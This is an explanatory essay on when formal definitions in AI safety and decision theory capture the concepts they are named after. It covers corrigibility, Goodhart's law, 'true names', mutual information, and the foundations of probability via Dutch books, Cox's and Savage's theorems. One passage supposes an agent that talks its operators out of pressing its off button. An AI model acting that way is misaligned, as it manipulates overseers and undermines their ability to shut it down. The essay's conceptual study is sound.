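# When a formal model in AI safety captures the concept it is named after

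## What it means for a formal model to capture a concept

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and AI alignment is the part concerned with getting them to pursue what people intend. Much of the work is experimental, but in some of it researchers write down a precise definition or simplified model, prove theorems about it, and draw conclusions about existing or possible future AI systems. A precise definition or model that stands in for an informal concept is a *formalism*. Alignment theory has formalisms for corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown from overseers without resisting or manipulating them), power, trust, reward hacking (scoring well on a target while defeating its purpose), and many other concerns that people first expressed in plain English.

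A theorem about a formalism is true of anything that meets the definition. Suppose a researcher defines a "corrigible" agent as one whose objective satisfies a certain equation, and then proves that agents of some design meet this definition. The proof would be just as valid if the researcher had called the property "Q", but nobody would find it reassuring. The name adds no evidence, so the theorem is a reason to expect that a real machine will let its operators switch it off only if a further argument links the equation to that behaviour.

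The computer scientist Richard Lipton writes in *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010) that a mathematical definition can miss the property its author was after, even though it cannot be wrong in the way a proof can. For example, the obvious definition of a curve in a square is a pair of continuous functions (x(t), y(t)), with t running from 0 to 1. Giuseppe Peano then found a curve that fits this definition but passes through every point of the square. Lipton takes this as a sign that the definition missed the intended concept. Ryan Williams, in a comment on the post, suggested instead that perhaps curves are stranger than anyone thought and intuition should give way. He wished for a good rule for deciding whether to revise the definition or the intuition.

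### Conceptual fit and applicability

A theorem about a formal model can mislead because of its definition or its assumptions. Suppose a definition counts an agent as corrigible if it never physically blocks its off button. An agent that talks its operators out of ever wanting to press the button meets this definition, but it is not corrigible in any ordinary sense. The definition has poor *conceptual fit*, meaning that the formal property does not match the informal concept, regardless of the system being considered. Now suppose there is a better definition, and a theorem that agents of a certain design meet it if they know exactly how their operators will react to every action. Even if the definition is perfect, the theorem does not apply to any real machine, because no real machine knows that much. The theorem lacks *applicability*, the match between a model's assumptions and the system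 to which someone applies the theorem.

A formal property F can also fit an informal concept C in only one direction, and the kind of theorem determines which direction matters. A safety guarantee shows that systems of a certain design have F. It follows that they have C only if F is *sufficient* for C, meaning that everything with F also has C. If the definition of F is too loose, this condition fails. An impossibility result shows that no system of a certain kind has F. It follows that no such system has C only if F is *necessary* for C, meaning that everything with C also has F, which fails if the definition is too strict.

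Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, call these two faults overgeneration, when the formal concept includes things that the informal one excludes, and undergeneration, when it excludes things that the informal one includes. Peano's square-filling curve is an example of overgeneration. Lipton's remedy of requiring the functions to be smooth excludes it, but also excludes the Koch snowflake, an infinitely crinkled outline that most people would still call a curve.

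The comments on *Math That Clicks*, an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, contain a small example of a definition that is sufficient but not necessary for the concept its name suggests. Turner had listed "contraction" among the mathematical terms whose definitions suggest their English names, since contractions bring points closer together. Formally, a function is a contraction if there is a single number γ below 1 such that the function shrinks the distance between any two points to at most γ times what it was. Every contraction brings points closer, but not every function that brings points closer is a contraction. For x of 1 or more, the function f(x) = x + 1/x brings any two points closer. It reduces the distance between 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.83, but the distance between 100 and 101 only from 1 to 0.9999, and no fixed γ below 1 covers all such pairs. A standard theorem says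 that every contraction on a space without gaps has a fixed point, which is a point the function leaves where it is. Someone who remembers contractions only as functions that bring points closer would wrongly conclude that f has a fixed point, when it has none because it always adds 1/x to x.

### Carnap on replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of replacing a vague concept with an exact one, a process he called *explication*. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set four requirements for the exact concept. It should be similar enough to the vague one that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. It should be exact, with explicit rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

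Similarity is a weaker requirement on this list than one might expect. Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", and gave the example of zoologists replacing the everyday concept Fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one, Piscis, that supported more biological laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the recent example of the International Astronomical Union, which in 2006 defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its gravity to pull it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The definition kept eight of the nine planets and excluded Pluto. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that similarity and fruitfulness inherently conflict, because people learn something from a new concept only to the extent that it departs from the old one.

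Carnap also held that a concept has no uniquely correct explication and that several may coexist for different purposes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on him explains. "This evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean that the hypothesis is now probable, with P(H|E) above some threshold, or that it is more probable than before, with P(H|E) > P(H). A positive test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 30% confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but, if the threshold is one half, not in the first. Carl Hempel had derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap traced it to premises that were plausible for different senses of "confirms". Anyone reading a theorem about "trust" or "power" has reason to check whether it mixes senses in the same way. Landsman argues in *Rigour from rules* that the choice among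 definitions is still not arbitrary. In mathematical physics, he says, definitions are conventions, but they grow out of empirical science and mathematics and are best seen as hypothetical.

Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when that vagueness is removed. This reply may be adequate for philosophy, but it is much less adequate for a safety guarantee, because redefining "shutdown" does not solve the operators' problem. Carnap could accept a definition less similar to the ordinary concept if it was more fruitful. A safety engineer can accept a definition that excludes some corrigible systems, but not one that includes systems that are not corrigible.

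W. V. Quine proposed a more modest standard, that the replacement need only do the jobs for which people needed the old concept. Mathematicians need ordered pairs to obey one rule: if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. Defining (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}} satisfies this rule, and on Quine's view no question remains about whether this is what an ordered pair *really* is. The approach works well when one can list the jobs completely. Lipton's example of sorting shows how easily a list can be incomplete. If a specification requires only that a sorting program output the same records in the right order by the chosen key, then sorting a table by surname and then by first name may put Alice Smith ahead of Alice Jones. This can happen because the specification doesn't require the program to keep the existing order among records with equal keys.

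### Toy models as evidence

Many results in alignment theory concern a *toy model*, a deliberately simplified setting such as a game between one human and one robot. Economists have long used such models, and Robert Sugden asked in *Credible Worlds* (2000) how anyone could learn anything about the world from them.

One of his cases is George Akerlof's market for used cars. Each seller values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should sell. But only the seller knows the quality, which is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. At a price p, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, which is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody will buy at any price. If neither side knows the quality of individual cars, trade goes ahead.

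Real used-car markets have not vanished, and Akerlof never thought they had. Sugden thinks the model describes a parallel world that the modeller has built, and that drawing conclusions about real markets from it is inductive, like drawing conclusions about Cleveland from Baltimore and Detroit. The inference is better justified when the model is a credible account of how things could have been. For the model to be credible, its assumptions have to fit together naturally and agree with what people know about real causes. He admits that this is far from a complete criterion. A later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, compares his account with rivals, including one in which modellers isolate the causal powers of real factors and another in which they explore concepts that explanatory theories will later use.

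A common way to support a toy model is robustness analysis, which means changing the assumptions and checking whether the result survives. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Sugden grants that such checks show which assumptions a result depends on, but argues that they only relate models to other models, and something else has to connect those models to the world. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected more harshly that robustness analysis tries to confirm a claim without any new observations. In the continuing debate, Jonah Schupbach holds that his account of robustness as explanatory reasoning covers models as well as experiments, Eric Winsberg has applied it to climate science, and *Robustness Reexamined* sets out the limits of that account when the evidence comes from models.

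Sugden's criterion is harder to meet in AI safety than in economics, because a theorist who models a machine more capable than any yet built has less existing knowledge to draw on. Thomas Schelling, whose checkerboard model of segregated cities is Sugden's other case, could use what sociologists and the public already knew about people's preferences over neighbours.

### Tests from within alignment theory

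Turner, who credits the idea to Andrew Critch, thinks the informal concept should lead to the mathematics, and the mathematics, stripped of suggestive notation, should bring the concept back to mind for someone who knows it. His example is gaining information about a hypothesis. Defining this as a rise in the hypothesis's probability is a natural first guess, but it fits only some cases, such as memorising a date or learning an address. A physicist who trusts Newton's mechanics also gains information when she learns that Mercury's orbit does not obey it, even though her confidence in the theory falls.

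A better approach starts from *desiderata*, properties stated in advance that any acceptable measure should have. Turner's desiderata for information are that more probable events carry less information, certain events carry none, information is never negative, and the information in independent events adds up. The last requirement is the most restrictive. Independent events with probabilities p and q happen together with probability pq, so the measure must satisfy I(pq) = I(p) + I(q), and the only decreasing functions that do so are multiples of −log p. With logarithms to base 2, one fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and two heads carry 2. The alternative measure 1 − p fails this requirement because it gives 0.5 for one head but 0.75 for two, when the sum should be 1.

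A *uniqueness theorem* states that only one formal object meets the desiderata, up to harmless rescaling. Turner's other examples include Cox's theorem for probability and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for utility. Such a theorem lets readers break the question of whether a definition formalises the right thing into smaller ones, namely whether the concept needs each desideratum and whether each formula states its desideratum correctly. People who disagree can then find out where, though they may well still disagree. For example, by the −log p measure, a page of random letters carries more information than a page of a novel. A reader who finds that absurd can trace the problem to the desiderata, which describe surprise and leave out meaning.

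John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses a geometric analogy to explain what goes wrong without uniqueness. Suppose intuition gives only the equation x² + y² + z² = 1, which describes a sphere, but the intended concept is a particular circle. Adding the equation z = 4x − y gives a circle, but the choice is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect that circle to behave like the concept in new cases. If intuition really supports a whole family of answers, the formalism should match the family.

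He calls a successful formalism a "true name", meaning a formulation that holds up under *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a capable system searches for ways to score well on a formal target. The background is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In the standard story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny useless ones, then rewarded it for total weight and got lumps of steel. Loose definitions that work well enough in conversation fail in the same way when a powerful optimiser aims at them.

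Wentworth also proposes recognising true names, before anybody relies on them, by looking for robust relations between separately defined terms. For example, force can be defined by how far it stretches a spring. People are confident that this definition will carry over to new cases because force measured this way equals mass times acceleration across an enormous range of experiments. For purely mathematical concepts, that confidence comes mostly from proofs. Lipton similarly recommends looking at a definition's consequences, and also counts it as evidence when very different definitions turn out to be equivalent.

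### The radio leak

Wentworth's main example is an electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal, which a spy might use to learn what goes on inside. The designers first make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but a clever spy still extracts information using higher-order statistics. In a simpler case, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the leak be R = X². The correlation between X and R is zero because the contributions of −1 and 1 cancel, but the spy can still tell from R whether X is 0.

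The designers should have asked for zero *mutual information*. The mutual information of X and R is the average of log₂[p(x, r) / (p(x)p(r))] over all pairs of values, and it is zero only when the two are independent. For R = X² it is 0.92 bits. Wentworth says that when the mutual information is zero, no analysis of the radio signal, however clever, will help the spy.

One critic answered that this is flatly wrong. The counterexample uses three bits. Let K be a secret bit, E a random bit that shows up in the device's electricity use, and R = K xor E the radio leak, which is 0 when K and E agree and 1 when they differ. Each row below has probability 1/4.

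| Secret K | Electricity E | Radio R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A spy who hears R = 0 knows that the case is the top row or the bottom row, but K is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information between K and R is zero, as is the mutual information between K and E. But a spy who also reads the electricity meter can work out K, because K equals R when E is 0 and is the opposite of R when E is 1.

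This is a problem for the example more than for the idea. Zero mutual information between K and R perfectly captures "the radio alone gives nothing away". The designers wrongly assumed that the spy has only the radio, which is a failure of applicability. The fix can be stated in the same formalism, by requiring that K have zero mutual information with R and E taken together, but the formalism cannot reveal that the electricity meter exists. As another participant in the exchange pointed out, a true name protects against clever use of the channels one has modelled, and can at best prompt a search for the rest, such as vibration or magnetic coupling between components.

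Another objection is that nobody can verify that a quantity is exactly zero. Two independent fair coins, each flipped three times, may both come up heads, heads, tails, and in that sample they look perfectly dependent. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Let u be the true value of an outcome and v a proxy that is never off by more than ε. Let a be the outcome that maximises v, and b the one that maximises u. Then u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value. The nail quotas failed because the number of nails tracked the nails' usefulness only among the factories that existed before anyone set the quota.

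The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise "never off by more than ε". This premise has to hold for every outcome the optimiser can reach, including those nobody has examined, and a finite set of observations cannot establish it. The critic raised this problem, arguing that people know physical systems only from samples. Others answered that engineers also know how they built the system, and that a thick enough lead wall brings the leak below any chosen tolerance. That may be true for radios, but such knowledge is harder to get for a trained AI system, because its designers do not write its inner workings by hand.

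### Whether clean definitions exist to be found

Searching for a formal model of a concept assumes that one exists. Richard Ngo's 2018 essay "Realism about rationality" is named after a mindset he saw in much alignment theory, the belief that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence or rational agency yet to be written down. He contrasted momentum, which a short formula captures exactly, with evolutionary fitness, a useful abstraction that no comparably simple formula computes for an arbitrary organism in its environment. He suspected that rationality is more like fitness. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, replied that a theory need not be more complex than the description of its domain. Agents in general take little detail to describe, while a human brain takes a lot, so a theory of agents could be simple even if a theory of human psychology never is.

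Wentworth's proposal led to a similar dispute about human values. Critics argued that values are inherently messy, and that so is the line between a person's real values and their biases. Wentworth replied that everything looks messy before people understand it. He had once argued with his adviser that biology was inherently messy, and now thinks he was wrong. He also argued that although the usefulness of nails is complicated, competitive markets with reputations produce useful nails, and economists have clean mathematics for such markets. The critics pointed out that this mechanism works only near present conditions, with factory owners who are not too clever. Wentworth thought this supported his case, because the mathematics specifies when the mechanism fails.

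Another objection, which does not depend on messiness, is that a person's preferences can contradict each other or concern things that do not exist, such as ghosts. Describing these preferences better will not settle what a machine should do about them, because that is a normative question. Letting the person judge in hindsight gives the machine an incentive to brainwash her. If this objection is right, "human values" may have no true name even if "information" has one, and optimism about formalisms has to be justified separately for each concept. Wentworth says it would count against his view if many able people failed to find a clean definition despite strong incentives, but he thinks the skill is still too rare for past failures to be much evidence.

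### The standard model of an agent

Many formalisms in alignment theory use a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each state also has a number called its *reward*. A *policy* determines which action the agent takes in each state.

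To compare policies, theorists add up the rewards, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, and a single reward of 10 after seven steps is worth about 4.8. Because rewards can depend on chance, the value of a policy is the probability-weighted average of this discounted sum. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

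An *expected utility maximiser* follows the same principle without the states and steps. It assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Given a choice between a certain outcome with utility 4 and a gamble with equal chances of utility 10 and utility 0, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's average utility is 5.

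Words like "agent", "action" and "reward" are borrowed from ordinary language. Mathematically, a reward is a number attached to a state, and the definition doesn't require the agent to want or notice it. A thermostat can be an agent in an MDP whose states are temperatures and whose actions are on and off, with a simple rule as its policy.

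## How probability was pinned down by axioms and representation theorems

Few formalisms have replaced an informal concept as thoroughly as the mathematics of probability. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began it in 17th-century letters about games of chance, and Andrei Kolmogorov published what became the standard axioms in 1933. But the informal word still covers several ideas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains. "Given the geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade" is about how strongly evidence supports a claim. "I'm not sure, but it will probably rain" expresses a person's confidence. "This radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years" is about physical chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. These can differ. If a coin is bent and nobody knows which way, its chance of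 landing heads is not one half, but one half may still be a sensible degree of confidence in heads.

Some writers have tried to replace physical chance with the frequency of an event, which can be counted. John Venn wrote of the proportion of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". On this view, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased. Later frequentists instead used the frequency that an endless series of tosses would approach. No coin can be tossed endlessly, and the limit also depends on the order of the results. For example, the proportion of even numbers approaches a half when the positive whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but a quarter when the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on.

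### Kolmogorov's axioms

Kolmogorov's axioms avoid this dispute. Let Ω be the set of all possible outcomes, and let an event be a set of outcomes. A probability function P gives each event a number such that:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The conditional probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), if P(B) is above zero. For a fair die, the probability of rolling a number that is odd or less than 4 is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6. Subtracting 2/6 corrects for counting 1 and 3 twice.

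A region's share of a country's area satisfies the axioms of probability. No share is negative, the whole country has a share of 1, and the shares of regions that don't overlap add up. If P is this share, "the probability of forest given the north" is the share of the north that is forest, and every theorem of the probability calculus holds, including Bayes' theorem. But unless someone is picking points on the map at random, none of these numbers is a probability in any of the informal senses. Mass and volume also satisfy the axioms when divided by the total, and so does the function that gives every true sentence 1 and every false sentence 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia article explains that nobody counts mass or area as an interpretation of probability because they do not play the right role in people's thinking.

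The axioms also leave most probabilities open. Carnap hoped to work out how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. For objects of k kinds, with k above 2, his later rules give the probability that the next object is of kind j as (sⱼ + λ/k)/(s + λ), where s is the number of objects seen so far and sⱼ is the number of those that were of kind j. If there are three possible colours of ball and seven of the ten drawn so far were red, the probability that the next is red is 8/13 (about 0.62) with λ = 3 and 17/40 (about 0.43) with λ = 30. Both choices obey Kolmogorov's axioms, and critics complained that nothing in logic favours one λ over another.

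The axioms therefore give rules for calculating with probabilities but don't settle what probability means. The most debated interpretation is degree of belief, or *credence*. Psychologists have found that people's credences often violate the axioms, so the claim has to be that credences *should* obey them. Philosophers and statisticians have defended this claim with arguments based on bets, the structure of reasoning, preferences and accuracy.

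### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the statistician Bruno de Finetti, measured a person's credence in A as the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose her credence is 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. She will pay 0.60 for a bet on each, or 1.20 in total. Exactly one bet pays out, so she loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. If both credences were 0.4, she would sell the two bets for 0.80 and have to pay out 1.

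A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss, and one exists for every violation of the axioms. For example, suppose someone has credence 0.3 that Alpha will win a race, 0.3 that Beta will, and only 0.5 that one of the two will. A bookmaker sells her the separate bets for 0.60 in total and buys the combined bet from her for 0.50. She then collects 1 and owes 1 if either horse wins, and collects and owes nothing if neither does, so she loses 0.10 whatever happens.

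John Kemeny showed in 1955 that no Dutch book can be made against someone who obeys the axioms. Without this result, the fact that people who violate the axioms are exposed to one would prove little. If someone's prices are probabilities, every bet they buy or sell has an average net gain of zero by their own credences, and so does any finite collection of those bets. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average, so no Dutch book exists.

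Kolmogorov also extended his third axiom to infinite lists of mutually exclusive events, and this extension has less support. It rules out a lottery that draws one positive whole number, with every number equally likely. Each number would need probability 0, since any positive value would eventually add up to more than 1, but then the probabilities would add up to 0 instead of 1. Jon Williamson defends the extension with a Dutch book of infinitely many bets, but de Finetti, the best-known advocate of Dutch book arguments, rejected the extension.

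A more basic difficulty is that betting behaviour is not the same as belief. A person may bet against her real opinion to mislead an opponent, and a large bet that she will sleep well tonight may keep her awake. She may also not want the prize if she wins. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Money also doesn't measure value evenly, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. De Finetti suggested small stakes, but Ramsey had already pointed out that people may not bother with small bets.

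Some of these problems go away if the stakes are in units of utility and an agent's credence is the price she considers fair for a bet, whether or not she would take it. The guaranteed loss then matters as a sign that she values the same thing inconsistently. A bet that pays 1 if A is true and a bet that pays 1 if A is false together guarantee a payment of 1. Someone who values the pair at 1.20 therefore values the same payment differently depending on what Ramsey called "the precise form in which the options were offered him".

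But she commits this inconsistency only if she values the pair at the sum of the two separate prices. Alexander Pruss has developed a rule, the level set integral, for valuing a collection of bets by its overall pattern of payoffs. A person who uses it can have credences that break the axioms and still escape every Dutch book, provided the credences meet certain weaker conditions. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, she would pay 0.60 for either bet alone but would refuse to pay 1.20 for both, because together they pay exactly 1. Since she avoids a sure loss, a defender of the Dutch book argument has to show on other grounds that her way of valuing bets is irrational.

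Even a version of the argument without flaws would leave a question about the kind of reason it gives. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) points out that the argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, which don't clearly bear on how well supported a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes an idealised Zen monk who forms beliefs about the world but has no desires. The monk will never bet, but something still seems wrong with his credences if he assigns 0.6 to both rain and no rain.

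### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published an argument that uses neither bets nor preferences. It appears on Turner's list of uniqueness theorems. Let Bel(V|U) be a real number that measures how credible V is given U. Cox imposed two conditions on it. First, the credibility of not-V should depend only on the credibility of V, so Bel(not-V|U) = S(Bel(V|U)) for some function S. Second, the credibility of "V and W" should depend only on the credibility of V and the credibility of W given V, so Bel(V and W|U) = F(Bel(W|V and U), Bel(V|U)) for some function F. Probability meets both conditions, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy.

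Cox concluded, under some smoothness assumptions, that any such measure of belief is probability up to a change of scale. For example, someone who reports the square of each probability would give heads and tails 0.25 each for a fair coin. These numbers meet both conditions, and taking square roots turns them back into probabilities.

The key step uses three claims in a chain, such as "it will rain", "it will rain hard" and "the river will flood after hard rain". One can combine the credibility of the first two and then include the third, or combine the last two and then include the first. Both orders must give the same number, so the combining function F must satisfy F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Cox showed that if a function with this property, called associativity, is also smooth enough, it must be multiplication up to a change of scale.

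The smoothness assumption excludes a real rival to probability. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave an example in which the credibility of "V and W" is the *smaller* of the two numbers that go into F, so a chain of claims is as credible as its weakest link. This F is associative, but no change of scale turns the system into probability. Cox's theorem does not cover it because the function "the smaller of x and y" has a kink where x equals y. Common sense offers little guidance on whether a rule for rational belief can have such a kink.

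*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) shows that smoothness is not enough either. Halpern constructs a measure of belief over only 12 possible states that meets Cox's two conditions, with S(x) = 1 − x and an F of any desired smoothness, but that no change of scale turns into probability. The states form four groups of three, with weights 3, 2, 6 in group 1; 5, 6, 8 in group 2; 3, 8, 8 in group 3; and 3, 2, 14 in group 4. Halpern multiplies the weights in each group after the first by a different power of ten. Belief in one set of states given another is the first set's share of the second set's weight, as in ordinary probability, except that whenever the second set includes all of group 4, a tiny amount δ moves from that group's first state to its second.

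| Group | First state, given the first two | First two states, given all three | First state, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, applying F to the two middle columns must give the last one. Groups 1 and 3 therefore give F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. Groups 2 and 4 give F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. These values differ, so F is not associative. No change of scale can turn these beliefs into probabilities, because F would then be multiplication on the new scale, and multiplication is associative.

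Cox's argument about chains establishes associativity only for numbers that occur one after another in some chain of nested sets. In Halpern's example, no chain contains 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in that order, so the two ways of grouping them need not give the same result. The same problem affects every finite set of possibilities, because it has only finitely many chains. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) adds that the equations in such proofs can have very different solutions depending on which numbers they cover.

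The beliefs in Halpern's counterexample differ from a probability function by at most δ, which can be as small as one likes, so someone who held them would notice little harm. But the counterexample weakens Cox's theorem as a reason for accepting probability, so it matters what the repairs assume. Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 by assuming that the numbers in such chains come arbitrarily close to every triple between 0 and 1, which requires an infinite set of possibilities. Halpern reviews the other options in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. One is to add irrelevant events to a finite problem, such as endless tosses of a fair coin, but then the person must have orderly beliefs about events she never wanted to consider. Another is to require the same F and S for every subject a person might think about. This fits Cox's philosophy well, but together those subjects must still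 supply chains close to every triple.

Alternatively, one can assume that F is associative everywhere. In his first article, Halpern accused Cox of overlooking the need for this assumption, but in the sequel he acknowledges Paul Snow's correction that Cox stated it in 1946. Halpern thinks the assumption makes the theorem less persuasive, because associativity and smoothness already imply that F is multiplication up to a change of scale, without any premises about belief. The version of the theorem that uses this assumption also needs S to satisfy yS(x/y) = S(x)S[S(y)/S(x)] for all x and y, including values that no actual belief takes. Probably no one would find that equation obvious without having seen the proof that uses it.

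The theorem is correct in several forms, but each needs assumptions beyond the two conditions that make the theorem attractive. Those conditions also assume that credibility is a single real number, so any two claims must be comparable. For example, a doctor must find the claim that a new drug works more credible than, less credible than or exactly as credible as the claim that a certain horse will win on Saturday.

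### Savage's representation theorem

Ramsey proposed measuring a person's beliefs and desires together from her choices. He first looks for a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind whether she gets the better prize on heads and the worse on tails or the other way round, her credence in heads must be one half. Gambles on that proposition let Ramsey measure how much she values everything else, and those values let him measure her other credences. Suppose she values C at 0, A at 4 and B at 10, and is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if it rains and C if it does not. Then her credence in rain is (4 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.4.

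The statistician Leonard Savage turned this approach into a full theory in 1954. His theorem is a *representation theorem*, a proof that anything obeying certain axioms can be described as if it had a certain structure. Savage defined an act as a rule that assigns a result to each possible state of the world. His postulates require that a person can rank any two acts, and that her rankings never go in a circle. If two acts have the same result in some states, those states must not affect which act she prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Her ranking of results must be the same in every state, and which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. The remaining postulates are more technical, and one requires that she can divide the states into parts as improbable as one likes.

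If she meets all of these, there is a probability function P and a utility function u such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The better-known theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities. The function u is unique once someone has chosen a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales, and the textbooks add that P is unique.

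That uniqueness depends on utility being *state-independent*, which means that a prize has the same utility whatever the state of the world. Suppose a woman's choices fit credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, with a prize x worth u(x) to her in either. Her choices also fit credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather, if every prize x is worth 0.625u(x) in rain and 2.5u(x) in dry weather. An act's expected utility is the sum of credence times utility across the states, and 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. Every act therefore has the same expected utility on either description, so nobody could tell from her choices which one is correct. The postulate about ranking prizes doesn't rule out the second description, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

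The man who bet on the end of the world is an extreme case. If he had refused to pay a penny for his million-pound bet, he might have thought the end very unlikely, or thought it quite likely but seen no use for the money. A theorist who insists on state-independent utility gets a unique probability by ruling out the second possibility in advance.

Lyle Zynda raised a different objection in 2000, that the same preferences can also be described using beliefs that are not probabilities. Someone who maximises expected utility with credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails can equally be described as having degrees of belief equal to the squares, 0.25 and 0.25, and weighing each utility by the square root of her degree of belief. Her choices are the same under both descriptions, but in the second her degrees of belief add up to only 0.5. The theorem therefore shows that a person with sensible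 preferences has probabilistic beliefs only if there is some reason to prefer the description that uses probabilities.

The natural reply is that squaring only changes the notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and that we should use the simplest notation. David Lewis held a more principled version, on which a person's credences just are whatever probabilities, paired with utilities, make the best sense of how she is disposed to act. This is a respectable view about belief, but it is a philosophical premise that Savage's mathematics does not establish. Someone who thinks that strength of belief is a real psychological quantity can accept the theorem and still ask whether that quantity adds up the way probabilities do. The reply also fails to explain away the two descriptions of the woman and the weather, which differ in more than notation, since she thinks rain no more likely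 than dry weather in one and four times as likely in the other.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011, earlier titled *Rejecting Representationalism*), conclude that representation theorems can neither explain what credences and utilities are nor justify the rule that people should have probabilistic credences and maximise expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems do not show that the probabilities constructed from a person's preferences are her degrees of belief. They still show that someone whose choices meet the postulates acts exactly like an expected utility maximiser, which may be all an economist predicting her behaviour needs.

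### Accuracy

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) wanted an argument that would apply even to the Zen monk, who has credences but no preferences. He treats credences as estimates of the truth. A perfect set of credences assigns 1 to everything true and 0 to everything false, and other sets are worse the further they are from it.

A common measure of the distance is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if A is true, and by symmetry it is also 0.52 if A is false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. Somebody with credences (0.6, 0.6) could therefore know, without learning anything about A, that (0.5, 0.5) is closer to the truth.

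A graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other shows why this always happens. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the probability functions are the points on the straight line between them. A perpendicular from any point off the line meets the line at its foot. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the point to either corner is the squared distance from the foot to that corner plus the squared length of the perpendicular. Moving to the foot therefore reduces the score by the same amount whichever corner is the truth. For instance, moving from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) reduces the score from 0.34 to 0.32 if A is true and from 0.74 to 0.72 if A is false. If the foot falls beyond a corner, moving to that corner still reduces the score in both cases. With more propositions, the line becomes a flat surface in more dimensions,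 and the reasoning is similar.

The weak point is the measure of distance. If we add up the absolute errors instead of their squares, (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so (0.5, 0.5) is no longer better. With three horses, exactly one of which will win, credences of 1/3 in each score 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while credences of 0 in all three score only 1. By this measure, it is better to be certain of each horse that it will lose.

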